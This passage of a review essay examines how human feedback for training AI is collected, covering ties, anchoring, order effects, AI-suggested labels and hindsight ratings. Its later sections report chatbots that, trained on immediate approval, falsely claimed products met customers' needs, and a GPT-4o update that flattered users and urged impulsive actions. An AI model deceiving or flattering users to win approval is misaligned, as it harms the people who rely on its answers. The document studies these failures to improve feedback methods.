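Chua and colleagues conclude from the 79% that picking a winner discards answers with majority support, but their totals don't show that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a given answer would have won a majority with a probability of 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 72%. About 80% of prompts would then have had at least two majority answers, and about 18% would have had at least two unanimously accepted answers. The real figures were 79% and 21.5%. However, the reasons participants wrote down suggest that they weren't clicking at random.

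The 70% figure is better evidence because it measures how often one person accepted several answers to the same prompt. Participants had read that there was "no single correct answer", which probably encouraged them to accept more. But if the researchers had asked only for the best answer, nobody could have said that several were acceptable.

Chua and colleagues also report that answer A looked dominant when they counted only the winning answer for each prompt. A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B received the most acceptances overall. Since 44 prompts had no clear winner, A's lead may largely depend on how the researchers broke ties. A reward model trained on comparisons would not necessarily have this problem, because it gives two answers the same score if people choose them equally often.

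### Tie, "both bad" and "unsure"

Suppose 100 evaluators compare two excellent summaries, and another 100 compare two summaries full of invented facts. In each group, 20 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 60 see no difference. If the only buttons are "A" and "B", both groups will probably split about evenly. With a "tie" button, the developer would learn that most people saw no difference. The developer would need separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" to learn that the second pair should not be used in training as examples of good writing.

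The developer then has to decide how to handle ties. Suppose 30 people choose A, 10 choose B and 60 call a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining judgments, and the Bradley-Terry gap is about 1.1. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A's share is 60% and the gap is about 0.4. Without a tie button, those 60 people might split evenly, which would also give a gap of about 0.4, or they might all choose based on something trivial, such as length. The developer couldn't tell which had happened.

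A "tie" means that the answers are equally good, while "unsure" means that the evaluator can't tell. Without an "unsure" option, an evaluator comparing two proofs she can't follow may click "tie". If one proof is correct and the other is false, the reward model will then learn to score them the same.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a 2022 experiment in which half of the evaluators had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. This may reassure developers who worry that an "unsure" button would give people an easy way out. In another project from that year, evaluators could mark their labels as uncertain. They did so more often for some kinds of text, which the trained model also had difficulty with.

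The Estonian study is less encouraging. Gailit and colleagues asked evaluators how certain they were of each score and expected them to be less certain about texts on which they disagreed, but the correlation was only −0.09. People can each be sure of opposite verdicts, so an "unsure" button can't replace asking several people. All of these evaluators were labeling texts, and people who compare long or technical AI answers might use the button more often.

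### Five percent or one in fifteen million

Answer formats have their largest effects on very small probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity and surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate was 5% for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute later asked people from the same sample again, in a different format. They first saw ten examples of probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction had been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000.

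The new format changed both the units and the examples, so the survey can't show which mattered more. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments that help separate their effects. People's estimates of small risks depended strongly on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Seeing other risks for comparison didn't reduce this effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. The new units and the examples therefore probably both contributed to the fall.

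There are plausible reasons for both. Someone who answers a percentage question in whole numbers can't go below 1% without saying that extinction is impossible. In the second format, a list that includes odds of 1 in 10 million may make an answer of one in millions seem normal, much like the range of hours in the television experiment.

Most respondents probably had no number in mind before someone asked, so neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million should be treated as what the public really believes. Public estimates are therefore a poor basis for calculating how much a society should spend on preventing extinction. The survey doesn't measure the actual risk, and it doesn't show how much the second format would have changed the estimates of the tournament's experts, since the institute tried that format only on the public.

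People's relative judgments changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. The public seems to have had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how likely any of them is, though individual respondents may have been less consistent than these group medians.

Comparisons may therefore be a better way to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describe plans to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning. They also want to test forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. They write that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about them, so the question may change the answer.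 Paying people for honest probabilities can't easily solve this, since nobody could collect the money after an extinction.

### Correcting for how people use a scale

Eckman and colleagues compare differences between evaluators to interviewer effects in surveys, where answers depend partly on who asks the questions. Developers can correct some of these differences afterwards.

The simplest method is to standardize each evaluator's scores. The developer subtracts the evaluator's average from each score, then divides by the evaluator's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose Carla and Dev rate the same three answers on a scale of 1 to 7. Carla's scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while Dev's have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

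| Answer | Carla | Dev | Carla, standardized | Dev, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After standardizing, Carla and Dev agree perfectly. But if they had rated different answers, and Dev's had been worse, the calculation would have erased a real difference in quality. Standardizing assumes that evaluators receive answers whose quality has a similar average and spread, which is reasonable if each gets a large random batch. Standardizing also can't restore distinctions that someone never made, so it would do little to improve the ratings of the Estonian evaluator who mostly used 0 and 100.

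Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, avoid the need for similar batches. Survey respondents rate their own situation and those of a few fictional characters, which are the same for everyone. (The method is unrelated to anchoring bias.) A developer could similarly have every evaluator rate the same three reference answers, one poor, one fair and one good. Suppose Carla gives them 2, 4 and 6, and Dev gives them 1, 2 and 4. If Carla then gives a new answer a 5 and Dev gives another one a 3, both new answers fall between fair and good.

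This method requires two assumptions. The first is that each evaluator judges the reference answers by the same standards as the other answers, which may not hold if evaluators recognize the reference answers as a test and take more care with them. The second is that all evaluators see each reference answer the same way and differ only in how they use the scale. This is plausible for an answer with an arithmetic mistake, but much less plausible for an answer about abortion.

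A developer can also use a statistical model to estimate how severe each evaluator is. The simplest model treats a score as the answer's quality, minus the evaluator's severity, plus random error. Evaluators don't all have to rate the same answers, as long as their batches overlap. Suppose Carla gives one answer a 6 and Dev gives it a 4, while Dev gives another answer a 5 and Eli gives it a 6. Dev seems to be two points stricter than Carla and one point stricter than Eli, so Carla is probably one point more generous than Eli, even though they never rated the same answer. In practice, the model needs many such overlaps to average out random error.

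The model assumes that an evaluator is equally strict about everything. If a nurse were strict only about medical answers, the model would wrongly raise her scores for poems. It also corrects low scores as if they were only a habit. If someone gives low scores because she objects to how a chatbot talks about her religion, the correction removes part of her opinion, which defeats the purpose of asking her if the developer wanted to give the public a say in the system.

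These methods can only adjust answers that people were able to give. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, someone who wanted cars to favor women clicked the same button as someone who wanted equality but had to choose, so no formula can separate their answers afterwards.

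## How strongly do suggested answers and earlier items pull a verdict?

What evaluators see just before answering can also change their verdict. Examples include a number already in the answer box, the previous item in the batch, or a verdict from an AI system. Some of these carry useful information and others carry none, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake.

### The anchoring index

Anchoring occurs when a number or answer that someone has just seen pulls a later judgment toward it. In the classic experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

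In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure of this pull, the anchoring index. It is the gap between the median answers divided by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. On Jacowitz and Kahneman's own questions, the index averaged about 0.5.

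A developer could measure anchoring in ratings the same way. Suppose evaluators score a chatbot answer on a slider from 0 to 100 that starts at 40 for half of them and at 80 for the other half. If the two groups' median scores are 58 and 70, the index is 12/40, or 0.3.

Anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls people's estimates toward it, is among the most reliable effects in psychology when people don't know the fact they are estimating. The Many Labs project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, and found a larger effect than the original study on all four.

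Anchoring is less certain when people say how much they value something. In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues had students write down the last digits of their social security number, and reported that students with high numbers then offered far more for wine and chocolates. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues later ran similar experiments and found only weak effects. An evaluator's score for a chatbot answer is partly an estimate and partly a statement of taste, so the large effects found with questions about Mount Everest may not apply to it.

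### Why would a number have this effect?

Psychologists have several explanations, and they differ in what they imply for the evaluator whose slider starts at 40.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. The evaluator would move the slider up from 40 and stop at the first score that seems reasonable. If so, more effort should reduce the effect, but they found that paying people for accuracy did not.

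Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued in 1997 that an anchor changes what comes to mind. An evaluator who asks herself whether an answer deserves a score of 40 notices its faults. She really does think less of it as a result, and would probably be less likely to choose it over another answer.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that anchors often change only how people use the scale. The evaluator's opinion of the answer stays the same, but a 58 feels more generous after a 40 than after an 80. In that case, the anchor would distort her ratings but not her comparisons. A developer can test for this without settling the debate by asking for both a rating and a comparison and checking whether the anchor affects both.

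People may also take the number as a hint. That is reasonable when the number is a score from an AI system that is usually right, but makes little sense when it comes from a wheel of fortune. An index of 0.3 would be pure error with the wheel, but with the AI score it could mean that evaluators rely on the AI too much or too little.

### Five ways to ask about the same tweets

Earlier questions can influence a verdict without suggesting any answer. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to judge whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and judged up to 50 tweets, and three people judged each tweet in each design.

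| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

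The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on to save effort, or that seeing the two labels together made people look for the difference between them and choose one. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but the second fits the hate-speech figures better. The "hate speech" box always came first, so people who stopped at the first box that fitted should have found more hate speech on this screen, not less.

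In the last two designs, people applied each label less often when it came second. Fatigue may be the reason, because they were rereading the same 50 tweets, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it. When the questions alternated tweet by tweet, order mattered much less. Asking about hate speech second lowered its share by 1.4 percentage points, and the share of offensive language hardly changed.

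An earlier experiment from the same research group, which Kern and colleagues summarize, found a larger order effect. People labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order made little difference for offensive language. People labeled 33.8% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. Both offensive-language figures were below the 40.0% from a single screen, whereas in the 2023 experiment two screens produced more offensive-language labels than one. A developer therefore can't assume that splitting a question across screens will always produce more labels.

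### What the trained models learned

Kern and colleagues then trained versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each design, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it, so that a model can't score well by always predicting that the label is absent.

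On test labels from all five designs, the offensive-language models scored between 77.2% and 80.2%, and the one trained on single-screen labels scored lowest. The hate-speech models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%. The model trained on labels from the last design in the table needed more data before it could recognize hate speech acceptably.

The design behind the test labels often mattered more than the design behind the training labels, and not every model did best on labels from its own design. For example, offensive-language models did worse than average on labels from the single screen, while hate-speech models did best on them. A developer who changes the screen between two rounds of testing could therefore see an unchanged model's score rise or fall.

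Each design had its own evaluators, and the experiment didn't repeat any design with different people, so part of the difference between the models may come from who did the labeling. The paper also doesn't show which design is right, since nobody knows the true share of hate speech. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several designs at once. This prevents the quirks of one design from affecting the whole dataset, but the developer has to build and test every version, and the averaged labels may still be wrong.

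### What the previous item does

Earlier items can change how an evaluator judges later ones, even if the question stays the same. Eckman and colleagues name two opposite effects from survey research. In a contrast effect, a rude tweet seems mild because it follows five vicious ones. In assimilation, the same tweet seems worse because the evaluator is now in the habit of finding fault.

Gailit and colleagues report that one of the Estonian evaluators who rated texts for subjectivity described something like a contrast effect. She thought that after several subjective texts in a row she had begun looking for signs of objectivity, and had rated the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but it might help explain why the evaluators' second ratings differed so much from their first.

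The usual remedy is to show items in a random order, shuffled separately for each person. An item then follows different items for different people, so the effects of earlier items partly cancel out. Shuffling has almost no downside when the items are unrelated, but it removes information when they belong together.

In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the order in which people hear recordings affects how they rate the speaker's emotions. They used 2,574 short recordings from 28 people who talked about their lives. Some evaluators heard the recordings in random order, while others heard each speaker's monologue from start to finish. Both groups rated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own.

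Evaluators agreed slightly more with each other when the order was random, but their ratings were further from what the speakers said they felt. For excitement in relaxed recordings, their ratings differed from the speakers' own by an average of 1.82 points in random order and 1.67 in the original order. The difference is small, and the comparison is biased toward the original order because speakers had rated each monologue as a whole. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an order by agreement alone.

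A chatbot developer can avoid most of this drawback by shuffling whole conversations while keeping the turns within each one in order. Jaiswal and colleagues did much the same with their second group of evaluators, who heard whole monologues in random order.

### How small is a small order effect?

Order effects looked minor in a large survey of Facebook users. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, wanted to shorten the survey by asking the most informative questions first, so they checked whether question order would distort the answers. In a version with 53 questions in random order, moving a question from the start to the end changed its average answer by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. The preceding question usually shifted an answer by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and most of these effects were too unstable to trust.

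They then compared a random question order to two fixed ones, with about 4,200 people in each group. Again, no average moved by more than about 0.3 standard deviations. The order had a clearer effect on who finished, since more people gave up when the most informative questions, many of which were controversial, came first.

These results seem to conflict with those from the tweets mostly because the researchers mean different things by "small". On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.3 standard deviations is 15 percentage points. The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across Kern and colleagues' five designs, a spread of only about 0.15 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues' figure is the worst case among dozens of questions, so answers to a typical question probably moved much less.

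Researchers using a survey to guess someone's answers to 30 other questions can tolerate an error of this size. It is too large for a developer comparing two models that differ by two percentage points, unless both models' answers appeared in the same positions equally often.

### Left and right

In a pairwise comparison, one answer must appear on the left or at the top. The best-known evidence that position matters comes from elections. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 1992 races in Ohio, where the order of names on the ballot rotated between precincts. In about half of the races, candidates did better where their names were listed first, by 2.5 percentage points on average. Voters who know nothing about the candidates have little else to base their choice on, and the same may be true of evaluators who see no difference between two answers.

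The effect may not appear in every task. The evaluators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* gave consistent ratings when the answers swapped sides, but they were rating similarity, which has no obvious reason to depend on side.

A developer can add position to the Bradley-Terry formula. If s is the advantage of being on the left, then

P(A beats B, with A on the left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + s)))

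When A is on the right, s counts against it. Suppose 60% of evaluators choose A when it is on the left and 50% choose it when it is on the right. Then rA − rB + s ≈ 0.4 and rA − rB − s = 0, so the true gap between the answers (rA − rB) and the advantage of the left side (s) are both about 0.2. A developer who always put the new model on the left would measure a gap of about 0.4, twice the true gap.

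Randomizing the sides gives A the correct average of 55% and the correct gap of about 0.2. This takes no extra work, but it doesn't improve the individual verdicts. In the simplest case, 50 of 100 evaluators would always choose A, 40 would always choose B, and ten would choose whatever is on the left. With the sides randomized, those ten verdicts are random. To identify them, the developer would have to show people the same pair again with the sides swapped, which doubles the work for every pair it checks.

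### When an AI fills in the answer first

Developers can save time through pre-annotation, in which an AI system proposes a label and a person corrects it. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Professional translators marked errors in German translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In one version, a program based on GPT-4 had already marked the likely errors.

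| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Correlation between two evaluators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the same person's scores two months later | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The program had marked 1.51 errors per passage, so the translators' final count was close to its own, although they moved, deleted and added marks. The program was designed to mark too much rather than too little, on the theory that deleting a false alarm is easier for people than finding a missed error.

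These figures don't show whether the extra errors were real. Song and colleagues found that translators working alone miss errors, so some of the increase is probably an improvement. Scores with AI marks also matched those from an earlier expert evaluation more closely. But higher agreement among the translators is weak evidence, because they all started from the same marks and would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

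Zouhar and colleagues tested whether translators blindly accepted an AI's marks by planting nonsense in some translations and leaving it unmarked. Translators with AI marks found the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, so they were not simply accepting the marks. But they scored the damaged version below the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for the others. The planted phrases were also absurd, such as "squirrels are never" in a sentence about a meeting, and a plausible mistranslation would be easier to overlook.

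The more serious problem is that the method may favor systems built on the same model as the program that marks the errors. GPT-4's own translations ranked first both with the program and with the translators who saw its marks. Zouhar and colleagues warn of this bias and suggest using two different models to mark errors. In RLHF, such a bias could train a new model to write in a style the program rates highly, with human verdicts appearing to support it.

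### Correcting the AI takes effort

People may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. On a typical screen, participants saw a figure for one kind of emissions in 2020 and judged whether it was correct. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one.

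People who had to type the correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The task had clear right answers that anyone could read in the table. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Participants' attitudes to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographics. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. These results don't justify hiring only skeptics, because the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, and a skeptic's advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, habitually doubting it could do more harm than good.

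The result about typing is easier to act on. A developer can have one person flag errors and then have a second person correct them. This requires an extra person, but the first no longer saves effort by answering "correct". The developer could also make accepting a suggestion take as much work as correcting it, for instance by asking people to click on the cell that confirms the figure, but this would use up much of the time that the suggestions were meant to save.

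Suggestions can have an even stronger effect when a choice depends more on judgment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favored candidates of one race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without suggestions but followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. They were judging applicants rather than AI outputs, but an evaluator who sees an AI's preferred answer before choosing is in a similar position, particularly if the two answers are about equally good.

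### Answering before seeing the suggestion

If a suggestion anchors evaluators, they could give their own verdict before seeing it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI system produced a confidence score for each finding and flagged those with at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the results and could revise it.

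Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The flag itself seemed to affect what they reported, in addition to the AI's confidence. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 20% of findings where the AI's confidence was just below 60%, which were not flagged, and 48% of findings just above 60%, which were. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%.

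Answering before seeing the AI's answer made people less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists were correct on findings that experts usually agree about.

| | Saw the AI's results at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The samples were also tiny, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual (0.1 instead of 0.05).

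Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, the same as the other group, though individual times varied so much that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. After seeing the advice, they changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They found the advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to feel that it slowed them down.

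The radiologists may have stuck to their first answers because they had already committed to them, or because reopening a finished case is tedious. Either way, having people answer first suits a developer who wants independent human verdicts, for example to check how good an AI judge is. It works less well when the AI is usually right and the developer wants the best possible joint answer. In that case, the developer could record both verdicts and send any disagreements to another person, which adds work only for those items.

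### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

An AI system can also help by finding information and leaving the conclusion to the evaluator. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people.

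The study focused mainly on 280 difficult sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant got 60.5% of these right, fewer than people did working alone.

With no help, participants were right 71.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Showing participants the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%).

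Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than with no help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people without the reasoning. A verdict alone did not clearly mislead them, though the result was close to significant. Participants had read several warnings that the assistant could be wrong, so warnings alone don't seem to be enough to prevent this.

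The confidence score made things worse even though the assistant's scores were fairly accurate and were all low for these sentences. This result isn't unusual. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that confidence scores and explanations often fail to make people rely on an AI the right amount, and can make them rely on it too much.

Quotations aren't neutral either, because the assistant chose them. An assistant that found sources on only one side could mislead people without stating a verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may sometimes have been sound even when the assistant's conclusion was wrong, which could explain why the evidence did no harm. However, they didn't check the evidence separately.

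The researchers got their best result by dividing the work. The AI assistant decided the sentences it was more confident about, and people with access to the evidence decided the other 280 by majority vote. Together they judged 91.3% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But under this arrangement nobody checks the sentences the assistant decides alone. Based on the published figures, it got about 125 of them wrong, roughly three quarters of all remaining errors.

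The benefit of the evidence didn't last. In a later round, people from the same pool were much better at checking facts without help, and their accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. A developer would miss such a change if everyone always had the assistant. Hiding the assistant on a random tenth of the items would reveal the change, but people would work more slowly on those items and, as long as the assistant still helps, make a few more errors.

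## Should people judge an answer at once or after seeing what it led to?

Evidence helps evaluators check what is already true, but much of what makes advice good happens after they judge it. Someone who asks a chatbot which used car to buy and rates the answer a minute later doesn't know whether the car will break down, so her rating is partly a forecast. More time to think wouldn't help much, because the information she needs doesn't exist yet.

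Some researchers explicitly ask people to predict what an answer will lead to. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had people rank four replies to someone who had asked for advice online, and for one question they had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently over the next few months. On most rating screens, evaluators decide for themselves how far ahead to look.

Foresight feedback is the judgment people give before they see an answer's consequences, and hindsight feedback is the judgment they give afterwards. A weakness of foresight feedback is that the evaluator bases her forecast on the answer she is judging. If a chatbot falsely calls a car reliable, she will expect fewer breakdowns and rate the answer higher. RLHF then makes such answers more likely. Asking more evaluators doesn't remove this error, because the error always favors the answer that promises too much.

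### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from the user's utility, which adds up how well things go for her after the conversation:

U = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

Here r0 is how good the first step is for her, r1 is how good the second step is, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less.

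Her utility depends on facts she may not know, such as whether a television has the resolution she needs. In simplified form, the two values are

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

where Σ means adding up over every possible state of the world s, and U(s) is the utility she can expect in that state, given what she decides to do. The only difference is in the probabilities. b(s) is how likely she thinks s is after reading the answer, so a misleading answer can change it. P(s) comes from a world model, a language model that simulates what happens next. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that a false claim in the answer can't affect P(s).

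The method adds two steps before the evaluator gives feedback. First, a real or simulated user acts on the advice, and then the world model simulates the result.

### The 8K television

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. A customer has one absolute requirement and a choice of three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. She then buys one product or leaves, and her true utility follows a simple rule:

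- If she buys nothing, it is 0.
- If she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement, it is −1.
- If she buys one that does, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. When two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one gives her 1 and the other 0.77.

In one case, the customer needed 8K resolution, and none of the three televisions had it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that two of them did, while one trained on hindsight feedback told her that none did. Suppose she is 90% sure that whatever the chatbot says is true, and buys the cheapest television she thinks is suitable.

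| | False claim | Honest "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Buys a television | Leaves |
| Foresight value | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0 |
| Hindsight value | −1 | 0 |

Judged at once, the false claim wins easily. Judged after the television arrives, it loses.

The rating question made the problem worse because its top score required "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", and the customer could not check accuracy before buying anything.

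### What training did to the chatbots

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, gave all the feedback during training in place of people. It played the customer, compared pairs of conversations as the evaluator and, in the main experiments, simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of its comparisons for training in each setting.

The table shows the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, on two training methods. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

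| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Under the utility rule, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight feedback fixed most of this, but its score of 0.18 is modest, since a chatbot that sent every customer away would score 0.

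Training on restaurant recommendations and course advice produced the same pattern. The effect also appeared on questions unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the shop, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues checked the language model they used as a stand-in for people by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its decisions to buy or leave matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are not many, and a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 tries.

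### Real people in the shop

Liang and colleagues also tested the finished chatbots with 200 people. Each person got a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The study counted a return as regret.

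| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Unsurprisingly, people think less of a chatbot after learning that it misled them, but their first ratings did not reveal the problem. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's initial satisfaction was not significantly correlated with how well they had actually done.

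The study took participants about five minutes, and they weren't spending their own money or buying something they needed. Their "hindsight" was one fact that the researchers already knew. A developer who also knew it could check the chatbot's claims against the product list. Hindsight feedback would be most useful when nobody can check an answer beforehand, and the study didn't test that.

### Quick approval and the GPT-4o update

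In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

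Immediate approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release, and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

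OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report what happens if only the thumbs signal is removed. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. So the case is good evidence that immediate approval can fail as a test before release, but weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from training on that approval.

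Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could act on both points by investigating thumbs-down clicks without rewarding the model for thumbs-up clicks. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 AI products that ask users for feedback and reported that there is little research to guide such choices.

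*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related pattern in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which relying on the AI could disempower them in ways they would regret. The paper suggests that short-term preferences may be a poor guide for training, but also that people may really want to defer to an AI. Asking the same users again a month later could help distinguish these explanations, since people who really want to defer should have no regrets.

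### Asking again two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried delayed ratings in everyday life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When they later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them both times, on average 44 hours apart.

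| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
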